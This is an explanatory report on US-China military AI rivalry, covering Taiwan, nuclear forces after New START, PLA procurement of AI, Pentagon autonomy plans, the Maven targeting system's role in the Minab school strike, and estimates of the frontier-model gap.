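# US-China military AI competition and the prospect of an AI-enabled peace settlement

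## The rivalry, and four ways AI could enter an agreement

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and both are building it into weapons, intelligence work and military command. Writing from Peking University, Qi (2026) says in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI’s Military Applications* that each country regards the other as its principal competitor and that neither is likely to make concessions on its own initiative. China wants a largely modernised military by 2035 and a world-class one by the middle of the century. Its planners are preparing for what they call "intelligentized warfare", in which AI shapes sensing, command and weapons. At Shenzhen in November 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in general terms that humans must stay involved in major military decisions. An AI-enabled settlement is a much more ambitious idea. It is an agreement between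 rival states that depends on AI to negotiate it, to check that both sides comply, or to enforce it.

### Taiwan

A war between the two countries would most likely begin over Taiwan, an island of about 23 million people and a major manufacturer of computer chips and AI servers. China and Taiwan have had separate governments since 1949, when the Communists won the Chinese civil war and the Nationalists fled to the island. Beijing regards Taiwan as a breakaway province, to be retaken by force if necessary. DNA India's *After Iran and Ukraine, will Taiwan be next war zone?* explains that American law requires Washington to ensure that the island can defend itself. Since the 1970s, successive administrations have deliberately not said whether American forces would fight for Taiwan, a policy known as "strategic ambiguity".

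In Beijing on 14 May 2026, Xi told Trump that the two countries would have "clashes and even conflicts" if they mishandled Taiwan, according to the Chinese account in Military Times' *China fires verbal warning shot at US over Taiwan* (2026). Chinese leaders routinely warn American presidents about Taiwan, but The Spokesman-Review's *Xi's threat to Trump cements Taiwan as top risk to US-China ties* called this Xi's bluntest language yet on the subject.

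Discussion of how soon a war might start tends to focus on 2027. Military Times reports that Xi has instructed the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, to be prepared to invade Taiwan by that year. The instruction doesn't mean China has decided to invade, and the 2027 target covers more than Taiwan. One of the target's benchmarks, according to Yuan's *China and AI-Military Integration* (2026), is to speed up the parallel development of networked and AI-based forces.

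Liu (2026), in *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war*, calls the countdown to 2027 a mirage. Michael DeSombre, a senior American diplomat, said in October 2026 that investors were overestimating the chance of a conflict by 2027. He cited strong deterrence across the strait and the severe repercussions Beijing would face (Taipei Times, *Strait war risk exaggerated*, 2026). General James Adams, the Pentagon's intelligence chief, gave more telling testimony to Congress, which UNIAN's *Китай нарощує ракетний арсенал для рішучої бійки за Тайвань* summarises in Ukrainian. Adams described a growing missile force and exercises that rehearsed a blockade of the island, but still judged that for China the risks and costs of forced unification probably outweigh the benefits. Taiwan is the most likely cause of a war, but none of the three expects one soon.

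### The nuclear balance after New START

Both sides would enter such a war with nuclear weapons. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest public count, and the Federation of American Scientists has since updated it to the beginning of 2026. In the table below, the military stockpile means warheads that the armed forces could use. Deployed warheads sit on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The last column adds retired warheads awaiting dismantling.

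| Country | Military stockpile | Of these, deployed | Total with retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | about 3,700 | about 1,770 | about 5,042 |
| Russia | about 4,400 | about 1,796 | about 5,420 |
| China | about 620 | about 34 | about 620 |

The American figure is based on a number the US government declassified in 2024. The Chinese figure is much less certain because China publishes nothing comparable. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), also gives 620, but this is weak confirmation because Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda produce the figures for both organisations. The Pentagon's count is close, having risen from the low 200s in 2020 to the low 600s through 2024.

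Estimates differ on how fast China is adding to that number. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, according to El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* (2026), although the same assessment found that production slowed in 2024. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that China added about 20 warheads in 2025. It would have to add 95 a year to get from 620 at the start of 2026 to 1,000 at the start of 2030. Even then, as SIPRI points out, China would have only about a quarter as many warheads as either of the other two has now.

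No treaty caps any of these three arsenals. The last to do so was New START, which took effect in February 2011 and limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each (those for long-range missiles and bombers). After a five-year extension, it expired on 5 February 2026. *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (Knox, 2026) says the two countries had not been without such limits since 1972, and warns that they could field hundreds of additional weapons within weeks and double their deployed forces within a few years. The treaty also required them to declare what they had deployed, so outside analysts have lost that source of information. In February 2026, *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (Arms Control Association, 2026) found no active negotiations on a replacement.

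China was never a party. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* restates China's position that Washington and Moscow must cut their much larger stockpiles substantially before asking Beijing to accept limits. The three presidents' joint declaration of 19 November 2026 did not change that position. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports a promise of dialogue on nuclear risks but no arms-control commitments. A US-China treaty on AI would therefore be between two governments that have never had a treaty limiting their nuclear forces against each other.

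### Why each side's caution alarms the other

A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes to be safer make its rival less safe and prompt a response. AI already contributes to the nuclear security dilemma between the United States and China. A country deters nuclear attack by keeping a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a first strike. Yuan, surveying Chinese military writing, finds analysts who fear that American surveillance with AI could locate China's launchers on land and at sea, and that better early warning would help American missile defences stop any surviving missiles China launched. Better surveillance and missile defence look like protection to Washington but like preparation for a first strike to Beijing, whose natural response is to build more missiles and keep a few warheads ready. Kristensen and Korda read China's recent deployments as an attempt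 to strengthen its second strike. American advocates of a larger arsenal then cite those deployments as a reason to add weapons. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the Chinese build-up is a response to American AI in particular.

Qi thinks "security dilemma" is too mild a term for this rivalry. In a textbook security dilemma, both states would accept the status quo if they could be sure of each other. He argues that the United States and China each also want to use the new technology to shift the balance in their own favour. If he is right, reassurance will help less than it would in the textbook case, because each side's fears are partly justified.

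Governments have two main tools for managing such a rivalry. The first is confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that reduce misunderstanding without limiting forces. War on the Rocks (2026), an American defence publication, gives the example of the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. American officials used it to head off miscalculation during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. The second tool is arms control, meaning agreements that limit what weapons or capabilities states may build, hold or use. New START, for example, set a binding numerical limit on each side's weapons.

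Confidence-building measures are easier to agree on than treaties, but also easier to drop. In 2023 Russia simply announced that it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European set of such measures. Treaties usually come with verification, a way for one party to check that another is complying, and sometimes with enforcement, a way to prevent, reverse or punish a breach. They can still expire, as New START did.

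### What there is to limit

AI is harder to control by treaty than missiles are because the same technology serves civilian and military purposes, cheating is hard to detect, and states are reluctant to disclose what their systems can do. War on the Rocks adds that great powers will hesitate to give up an advantage whose size nobody yet knows.

Part of the difficulty is physical. Once trained, a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day) is a very large file of numbers, which is easy to copy and hide. Training and running the model take computing power, or compute, mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Data centres occupy buildings and use a lot of electricity, so an inspector is more likely to find and count them than to find a file. A limit on compute is still indirect, because it restricts how much computing a country may do but not what the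 resulting model is used for.

Military uses of AI raise a different problem, because the same drone can be part of a decision-support system or an autonomous weapon, depending on how it is used. Suppose a drone has a camera, an explosive charge and software that recognises mobile missile launchers. An operator flies it along a coastal road, and the software marks a vehicle as a probable launcher and sends him the picture. He checks that it is not a fuel lorry and presses a key, and the drone dives. Here the software is a decision-support system, which sorts data and proposes targets or actions for a person to approve or reject. The next day the enemy is jamming radio signals, so the operator sends the same drone to patrol the same stretch of road for an hour and attack any launcher it recognises, without further instructions. The drone is now an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks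 targets without further human action once it is activated.

The drone's airframe, camera and explosive have not changed. An inspector who took it apart might find that it was capable of both uses and still not know which its owner intended. The human role can also shrink without disappearing. An operator with four seconds to approve each of a hundred targets is formally using decision support but may be deciding very little. The Pentagon's rule on the subject, Directive 3000.09, governs design and procedure but does not specify how much human judgment is appropriate. By Qi's summary, it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and that senior officials review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

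Both governments are most wary of using AI in nuclear command and control. This covers the sensors, communications, procedures and people through which a leadership learns of an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons, and sends the order to its forces. Kristensen and Korda report a working assumption that AI mostly does supporting jobs here, such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance, and stays out of launch authority and targeting. Secrecy makes this hard to confirm. Even if a human makes the final decision, AI may influence it by helping to prepare the warnings and assessments that person relies on.

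### Four roles for AI in an agreement

"An agreement on AI" and "an agreement made possible by AI" sound alike and are different things. AI can have any of four roles:

- It can be the thing limited, as in the 2024 statement by Washington and Beijing that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- It can be an adviser or mediator, for instance a model that reads both governments' positions and drafts a rule on how close their warships may come to each other.
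- It can be an inspector, for instance a system that compares satellite pictures with each side's declared list of data centres and flags any building that is missing from the list.
- It can be an enforcer, for instance a system that cuts off a country's AI chips once it has established a breach, whether or not that country's government consents.

All of these examples except the 2024 statement are hypothetical. An agreement may also give AI more than one role. A cap on compute policed by human inspectors would limit AI without relying on it, so it would not be an AI-enabled settlement. A treaty on missile silos that relied on AI to read satellite images would be an AI-enabled settlement, even if it placed no limits on AI.

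Evidence about one role mostly doesn't apply to the others, because each role can fail in its own way. Whether states can limit AI depends on what outsiders can count and how quickly a state would gain from cheating. A model's skill at drafting compromises does not make hidden chips easier to find. Mistakes by an AI mediator do limited harm, since either government can reject a bad draft. A trial in which people on opposite sides of a question liked a model's compromise text would be real evidence for AI as a mediator, but almost none for AI as an inspector, which has to work against a party that is spending money to deceive it.

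The same error rate does more harm in an AI enforcer than in an AI inspector. Suppose that an AI inspector examines 10,000 buildings, of which 5 are secret data centres. It catches 99 per cent of the secret ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the innocent ones. It will raise about 105 alarms, of which 5 are real and 100 are false. This is an excellent result for an inspector, because human teams can visit 105 buildings but could never have visited 10,000. However, an enforcer that acted on every alarm would punish an innocent party about twenty times for each real breach it caught.

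Reading satellite pictures more accurately would reduce that problem, but it would not settle whether either government should be able to switch the enforcer off. An enforcer needs power over the states it polices. If either government can switch it off, it does not bind them, but if neither can, they have no remedy when it malfunctions or someone seizes control of it.

### The question between the two camps

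Rivals may fight even when a bargain would leave both better off, because each side hides its real strength and resolve, and neither can commit to keeping a promise it would later benefit from breaking. The hopeful case is that AI might help with both problems. An AI mediator could search for terms that human negotiators would miss, an AI inspector could watch more sites than any human team, and an AI enforcer could make a promise binding on a government that would later prefer to break it. The two countries share at least some interest in trying. Qi expects no concessions in the competition itself but still sees room for hotlines and perhaps for limited sharing of testing practices, because both sides stand to lose if a military AI system misleads its own commanders.

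The opposing case is that AI gives rivals new reasons to fight before they reach any agreement. A state that expects its rival to gain a decisive lead may prefer to act early. Qi describes a nuclear version of this risk, in which AI makes hidden missiles easier to find. The stronger side is then tempted to strike the weaker side's missiles, and the weaker side has to consider launching them before it loses them. An agreement that relies on AI would also have weaknesses that older treaties lacked. Whoever trained an AI mediator might have biased it, a party that cheats might learn what an AI inspector misses, and a hacker might take over an AI enforcer.

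Much of the disagreement is about whether a government could have good grounds to trust an AI system that it did not build alone and that its rival has strong reason to tamper with. People also disagree about what to compare such an agreement with. An agreement that depended on AI might look reckless next to a working treaty with human inspectors. But Washington and Beijing have no such treaty on nuclear weapons or AI, so optimists can fairly ask how the risks compare with those of having none.

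## What AI the Chinese and American armed forces use and are buying

Any agreement on military AI would have to start from what the two sides have, but there is more public evidence about American systems than Chinese ones. American forces used AI to help choose thousands of targets in Iran in 2026, and journalists and United Nations investigators have since looked closely at one strike that went wrong. The Pentagon also publishes its budget requests. Outsiders studying China's systems rely mostly on doctrine, procurement notices, a military parade and reports of tests.

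News coverage often blurs how far along a system is. A government may announce it, ask for money or bids, order it, test it and finally field it, meaning that military units use it. Many projects are never fielded. Headlines in September 2026 described a new American command for autonomous warfare as already created, although the Pentagon's target date for it is October 2027.

### Intelligentized warfare and military-civil fusion

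Chinese leaders describe the PLA's modernisation as a progression from mechanisation, which brings in advanced machinery, to informatization, which adds networks and data, and then to intelligentization, which adds AI and other new technologies. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) explains that the PLA is now working on the last two stages together. This makes sense because software for sorting battlefield data is of little use until networks deliver the data.

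The Pentagon thinks China's main theory of how to fight is "system destruction warfare", which means paralysing an enemy by hitting the communications, sensors and command posts its forces need to fight together. The PLA's core operational concept, "multi-domain precision warfare", is to use AI to help find those weak points and strike them. If an American carrier group were approaching Taiwan, a planner who followed these ideas would look for the satellite link, radar aircraft or tanker the group could least do without, rather than try to sink every ship. He would want software that combined satellite images, radio intercepts and shipping data to find that target quickly.

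The PLA also wants AI because it lacks confidence in its officers' judgment. Probasco and colleagues say it sees decision-support systems as a way to compensate.

Military-civil fusion is Beijing's strategy of drawing on the civilian economy for military technology. China's large defence conglomerates have struggled to develop the technology intelligentization requires, so the PLA has turned to commercial companies, including many that have never worked for it. It has to advertise to reach them, and much of the advertising is public.

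### What the PLA asked companies to build

Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), assembled more than 9,000 AI-related documents that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. Almost all were procurement announcements, notices of intent to buy, requests for quotations or open tenders. The researchers picked the documents out of a larger body of procurement documents using keywords and a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which also translated them into English. They then read a large subset and checked the translations against the original Chinese.

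The figure of 9,000 includes any document that "may involve" AI systems, along with hardware that might run them and work such as collecting or labelling data. The researchers did not count requests by task or technique because many were too vague to classify. Their study therefore shows which subjects came up often, but not how much the PLA wanted each one. The notices are no longer online, and the researchers left out references to them because of their sensitivity, so readers cannot check individual documents.

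Many of the requests were for decision-support systems. At the highest level, the PLA wanted software that would gather news, social media posts and business data, display events on a map and predict unrest, political tension or natural disasters. At least one request was for a tool to help operational commanders plan their response to major events at home and abroad. Closer to the battlefield, the PLA wanted a system that would automatically match intelligence from several sources to the location of a target.

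The PLA made many requests for this kind of matching, which engineers call data fusion. Fusion is useful because each sensor has blind spots. A radar satellite can detect a large ship through cloud but may not distinguish a destroyer from a freighter. A radio receiver may identify the destroyer by its radar signals but get only a rough direction. Software that matches the two reports can establish what the ship is and where it is. The most ambitious requests were for systems that would combine data from many types of sensor, including optical sensors on foreign-owned satellites, to follow several moving objects at once.

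American doctrine divides targeting into six steps: finding a target, fixing its location and identity, tracking it, choosing a weapon and a time, attacking, and assessing the damage. Most of the PLA's targeting requests concerned the first three steps, and a few concerned damage assessment. This is only weak evidence that the PLA is keeping AI away from the decision to attack, because the study left most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles to a later paper and could not include classified purchases.

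The PLA repeatedly sought ways to find submarines. American submarines are generally harder to detect than Chinese ones and could matter a great deal in a war over Taiwan. The PLA wanted AI that would recognise underwater objects from sonar data. It also wanted maps of ocean noise, salinity and temperature, which affect how sound travels through water. Other requests were for algorithms to work out the orbits and orientation of satellites. Some of the space requests may be less aggressive than they look, because the Chinese term for "target detection" can also mean ordinary object detection.

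The PLA requested a system that could control a swarm of more than 80 drones at once over distances of more than 200 miles. In other requests, it sought communications that would let mixed groups of uncrewed vehicles share data. It also wanted systems for use well beyond the battlefield, including a deepfake system that would collect material in at least ten languages and swap faces in videos, and a security system with more than 1,000 cameras and more than 250 drones.

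Most of the requests had relatively small budgets, although the researchers give no typical sum. Many had deadlines of three to six months after the contract was signed, and none was for a major weapons system. The researchers conclude that the PLA was probably buying prototypes and expected little from any single project. Many notices required bidders to have been in business for at least three years, but the PLA also requested models from DeepSeek, which was founded in 2023. In some documents, the PLA sought advanced chips designed by the American companies Nvidia and AMD.

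The study covers only what was requested. A tender may attract no good bids, a contract may produce nothing that works, and a working prototype may never reach a unit. Probasco and colleagues have no information on how well any resulting systems performed, and say they cannot tell how far the PLA has adopted them.

### The parade and the 200-drone test

China displayed autonomous drones at a military parade in September 2025, which American officials used to assess China's capabilities. Harici's *Pentagon warns China and Russia lead US in autonomous weapons development*, a summary of a New York Times report, says Washington then urged American defence companies to speed up. Anduril, a military drone start-up, began producing an AI-supported aircraft in February 2026, three months ahead of schedule and in direct response to the Chinese display.

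A parade is good evidence that China has built the hardware and wants foreigners to see it. It does not show how well the software works, whether the drones can cope with jamming, or how many military units have them. The American reaction to this hardware is better documented than what the hardware can do.

In a reported Chinese test, one soldier supervised about 200 drones. If each drone needed just one decision a minute, the soldier would have 0.3 seconds to make each one. The drones must therefore have done most of the flying and searching on their own. Whether such a swarm would count as an autonomous weapon in combat depends on whether the soldier approves each attack or just launches the swarm and watches. The test involved far more drones than the 80 aircraft in the procurement request, but in combat, an enemy who jams the radio links and shoots at the drones would make supervision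 much harder.

### What the Pentagon wants to spend on autonomy

The published figures for planned American spending on autonomous systems are confusing. Harici reports a request for more than $13 billion in additional funding but doesn't name the budget year. This is probably an earlier request, because the Pentagon's proposal for fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, is several times larger.

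That proposal includes about $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, nearly 240 times the roughly $226 million it had previously received, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon’s New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026). The proposed total for drones and defences against drones, including that $54 billion, is about $74 billion.

MeriTalk's *Hegseth Signals New Autonomous Warfare Sub-Unified Command* almost certainly lists the same roughly $54 billion twice. It gives $53.6 billion for an initiative called Drone Dominance, "an additional" $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems, and $20.6 billion for counter-drone systems, which add up to about $128 billion. Without the additional $54 billion, the total is $74.2 billion, which matches the other account. Of the roughly $54 billion, $39.2 billion is for multi-year investments in procurement,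 factories and advanced technology, so the Pentagon would probably spend much of it after 2027.

These figures are all requests, and Congress decides how much the Pentagon gets. Once Congress funds a drone programme, the Pentagon still has to sign contracts, receive the drones and train crews before it can use the drones.

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 is also a statement of intent, which shows more about how fast Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants to move than about what units have received. Hegseth promoted his AI plans in a speech at the headquarters of the rocket company SpaceX in Texas. He appointed Cameron Stanley, an Air Force veteran who had recently worked in the private sector, as the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, according to Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, an official news story. Stanley was to work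 with a team that included people from private companies. The emphasis was on removing internal obstacles to building AI.

### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, in a speech at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia. It would be a combatant command, one of the top-level organisations that run military operations for a region or a function. The United States has 11 of them and last added one, Space Command, in 2019, according to the Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Despite that headline, the command does not exist yet. A memo Hegseth released after the speech sets a target date of 1 October 2027, and The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress* reports that Congress must approve the command first.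 A Senate committee had backed the idea in its draft of the annual defence policy bill, but the House would also have to agree.

Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that the new command is meant to combine and improve the military's drone operations. Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities", which would mean that, as well as directing forces, it would control people, money and purchasing as the Army or Navy does. He argues that drone warfare changes too quickly for the usual process, in which one organisation buys equipment and another fights with it. He takes this lesson from Ukraine, where drones have caused about 70 per cent of Russian casualties, according to an estimate in the Reuters story. He thinks the war favours whichever side adapts faster, whatever type of drone it uses.

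The Autonomous Warfare Command would cover autonomous and robotic systems across all the services, according to Trevithick (2026) in *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*. Two weeks after the announcement, Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service would also set up its own component of the command. The Pentagon had not said who would lead the command or how it would work with the services' existing programmes. Among those programmes, uncrewed vessels already carry out maritime surveillance in the Middle East, while the Air Force and Navy are still developing semi-autonomous drones to fly alongside crewed fighters.

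Several other American bodies have similar names. In April 2026 the general in charge of US forces in Latin America and the Caribbean ordered the creation of a regional unit, which he announced in U.S. Southern Command's *SOUTHCOM establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). About a week later Hegseth told Congress he would soon announce a "sub-unified command", which sits beneath an existing combatant command. DefenseScoop asked the Pentagon whether he meant the regional unit, and an official referred its reporters to his testimony. Hegseth has since created the sub-unified command, according to *Autonomous Warfare*, a page from the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon.

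| Body | Intended role | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | Receives the main autonomy budget | Exists; about $54 billion requested for fiscal 2027 |
| Southern Command's Autonomous Warfare Command | Uses uncrewed systems in one region | Its commander ordered it in April 2026 |
| Sub-unified command for autonomous warfare | Sits beneath an existing combatant command | Promised in April 2026; DIU describes it as created |
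| Autonomous Warfare Command | Builds autonomous forces for the whole military | Announced; needs Congress; target date October 2027 |

In the meantime, Project Agincourt is to prepare the way by pairing military operators with entrepreneurs. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* also describes Project Meridian, a study of future warfare that is due to report on 28 January 2027. Elon Musk of SpaceX, former House Speaker Newt Gingrich and Anduril founder Palmer Luckey lead the study. It will identify gaps in American capabilities that Anduril could profit from filling.

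### How Maven turns data into strikes

American forces have fielded the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system, and used it in a major war. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to search drone video for possible militant hideouts. The software company Palantir has since expanded it into a tool that takes in more than 150 kinds of data and helps commanders plan attacks. In late 2024 it incorporated Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic.

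In March 2026 Stanley described how commanders use Maven, and Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, sets out the steps. Imagine an air-defence radar outside an Iranian city:

1. A sensor picks up the radar's signal, and a satellite photographs the site. Maven places both pieces of information on a shared map of the battlefield.
2. A commander asks for a list of radar stations in order of importance. The software produces the list, with this radar near the top.
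3. Maven identifies the unit best placed to attack the radar and suggests a weapon and a direction of attack.
4. An officer reviews the proposal and approves it on the screen, and the unit carries out the strike.
5. The software reads the damage reports and produces a new list, which may include the same radar if it is still working.

Commanders previously had to consult eight or nine separate systems to do this. Maven influences what the officer sees and how many proposals reach him, but it does not make the final decision. The formal process also includes intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and launch crews.

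Operation Epic Fury, the American air and missile campaign against Iran, began on 28 February 2026. The White House says US forces hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. These included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets and 1,500 air-defence targets. US forces made more than 1,000 of the strikes in the first 24 hours. Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

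Anthropic no longer supplies the US military. According to Klare, the government barred the company because it refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, then recruited OpenAI and others to replace it.

Speed was the main attraction. Staff once needed hours to list proposed targets and assess how each fitted the aims of an operation. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (Centcom), said AI let American leaders decide faster than the enemy could react. But speed also multiplies the effect of bad data. If one target entry in a thousand were out of date, a campaign of 13,000 strikes would hit 13 places that were no longer what the military thought they were.

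### The school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Klare puts the death toll at over 170. No other American targeting error this century has killed as many children.

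The Pentagon has not published its investigation. Most of what the public knows comes from officials who took part in it and spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. Several newspapers have carried or summarised that reporting, so their agreement does not independently confirm it. The officials describe a series of failures in which the roles of old data, AI and missing human checks can be distinguished.

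The school was still on file as a military facility because its record had not been updated. It stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. Commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided it from the base by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. In 2019 an American analyst recorded changes at the site, but in a tool with no link to the main target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries, and its automated replacement is years late.

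According to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, targeting officials used pictures that were about seven years old and did not show the school. But pictures from 2019 should have shown the walls and the football pitch. Either the pictures were older than reported and nobody had collected new ones, or they did show the changes and nobody recognised what they meant.

Maven received the site with the wrong label, and the site then became a recommended target for the first day. The recommendation was reasonable if the label was right, because the Revolutionary Guard's navy was high on Centcom's list. Officials criticise how people used the system and have not said that Maven misread an image or invented a target. Some Centcom staff expected Maven to warn them about old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data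 and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

Since the strike, Palantir has added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. An anonymous source says it has already caught some anomalies. If so, an automatic check was probably possible before the war, but nobody had built it. In March, officials told the New York Times that the mistake was due to human error and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. This is compatible with the later criticism of over-reliance on AI, because the software may have worked as designed while people trusted it to do something it wasn't designed to do. Researchers call the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it "automation bias".

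**Missing human checks.** The Pentagon had teams that worked to reduce civilian harm by mapping the people and buildings around a target. Hegseth had cut them by roughly 90 per cent, and Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site, partly for lack of staff and partly because officials had decided not to involve Centcom's team in planning. The review had become routine but was not mandatory. It is also unclear whether Centcom carried out target vetting, another optional check, which tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official cited by The Decoder said it would be unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign.

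More reviewers might not have been enough at this pace. If a civilian-harm check took half an hour, checking 1,000 targets would take one person 500 hours, or a team of ten 50 hours each. Reviewers would have had to concentrate on sites near homes, schools and hospitals, and might have skipped a site that the database listed as purely military. The officials do not know whether a review would have saved the school.

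Of these failures, the outdated entry did the most to cause the strike, because a correct entry would have kept the school off the list however fast the software worked. AI made the bad entry more dangerous by moving it quickly through the process and giving some staff the false impression that it had been checked. The Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming first day also left people less time to notice the error. The same mistake could have happened in a slower, less automated campaign. In the 2021 Kabul drone strike, for example, American forces misidentified their target and killed 10 civilians.

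In September 2026 the United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran reported that American forces had a duty to check what the building was before attacking it, and that their lapse "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the school strike and another that killed 22 people in the town of Lamerd were war crimes. The finding is not binding. The Pentagon declined to comment on it, and the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility for the school strike.

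Hegseth promised in March to share the truth "when we have it", and Centcom appointed a general from outside the command to investigate, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*. By September, officials involved said the investigation had been almost complete for several months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to delay publication until after the elections at the earliest. Draft provisions in both houses of Congress would force the report's release. Until the report is published, outsiders cannot check the anonymous accounts against the record of what Maven displayed and who approved the target.

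## Who is ahead, and whether this is an arms race

Neither country leads on every measure, and the evidence is much better for some measures than for others.

| Measure | Probably ahead | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | United States, by roughly four to eight months | Good up to mid-2026 |
| Chips and data centres | United States | Good on who leads, weak on by how much |
| Drone production and swarms | China in manufacturing, unclear in swarms | Weak |
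| AI in command | United States | Good for American systems, poor for Chinese ones |
| Combat experience | United States | Good |

### Frontier models

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model that held the top score was American. Epoch measured China's lag on each day as the time since the best American model had scored no higher than that day's best Chinese model. The lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14.

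Epoch's more recent estimate compares open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which stay on their developers' computers. This is a reasonable proxy for comparing China with the United States, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. From January to late May 2026, open-weight models trailed by an average of four months. For example, Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model released in April, scored about 152. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored about 153 the previous November, so Kimi was at least five months behind at release.

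The four-month average is a low estimate of the lag. Epoch treated an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5 per cent of resampled versions of the data. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the average lag grew to six months. The average gap was 8 points, or about seven months of progress, since the top score has been rising by 14 points a year. Epoch says the true lag may be longer still. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them harder to the public ones, and closed laboratories do not always release their best models.

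*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) covers only hacking ability. It estimates that leading open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released in the first nine months of 2025. The best open-weight model AISI tested, China's GLM-5.2, matched closed models from four months earlier on tests of individual skills. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older.

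AISI warns against drawing conclusions about abilities other than hacking. It also probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it did not try to get the best performance out of them. The narrowing may not last. In April 2026, two American models made some of the largest jumps AISI has seen, and the lag will grow by a month each month until an open-weight model makes similar jumps. AISI does not predict whether one will.

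AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier across a range of subjects. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, was significantly worse at hacking than the latest frontier models. The Decoder reported that it still beat GLM-5.2.

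Stanford University's annual AI Index, by contrast, says the gap between the two countries "has effectively closed". Business Today (2026) reports that the Index based this on a 2.7 per cent lead for Anthropic's top model in March. This conflicts with the other estimates less than it seems to, because a small difference in score can take months to make up. Epoch's 8-point gap was only about 5 per cent of the leading model's score.

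Industry leaders tend to see a closer contest than officials do. Clément Delangue, head of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, said in August that he would not be surprised if Chinese models started to dominate the frontier by the end of 2026 or in 2027. The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* reports both his view and American accusations that six Chinese companies copied American models by distillation, which means training one model on another's output. The Chinese embassy in Washington has called such accusations baseless. If the accusations are true, some of China's progress depends on having better American models to copy, which would make it easier to stay close behind than to overtake.

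### Chips, drones and experience of war

JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) calls hardware the clearest American advantage. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China's own chips are "probably many years behind" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He was defending American policy at the time, and Chinese developers may be getting more out of domestic chips than he suggested. DeepSeek reportedly trained its V4 model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. China also has more room to expand its electricity supply, which JPMorganChase expects to matter more as data centres grow.

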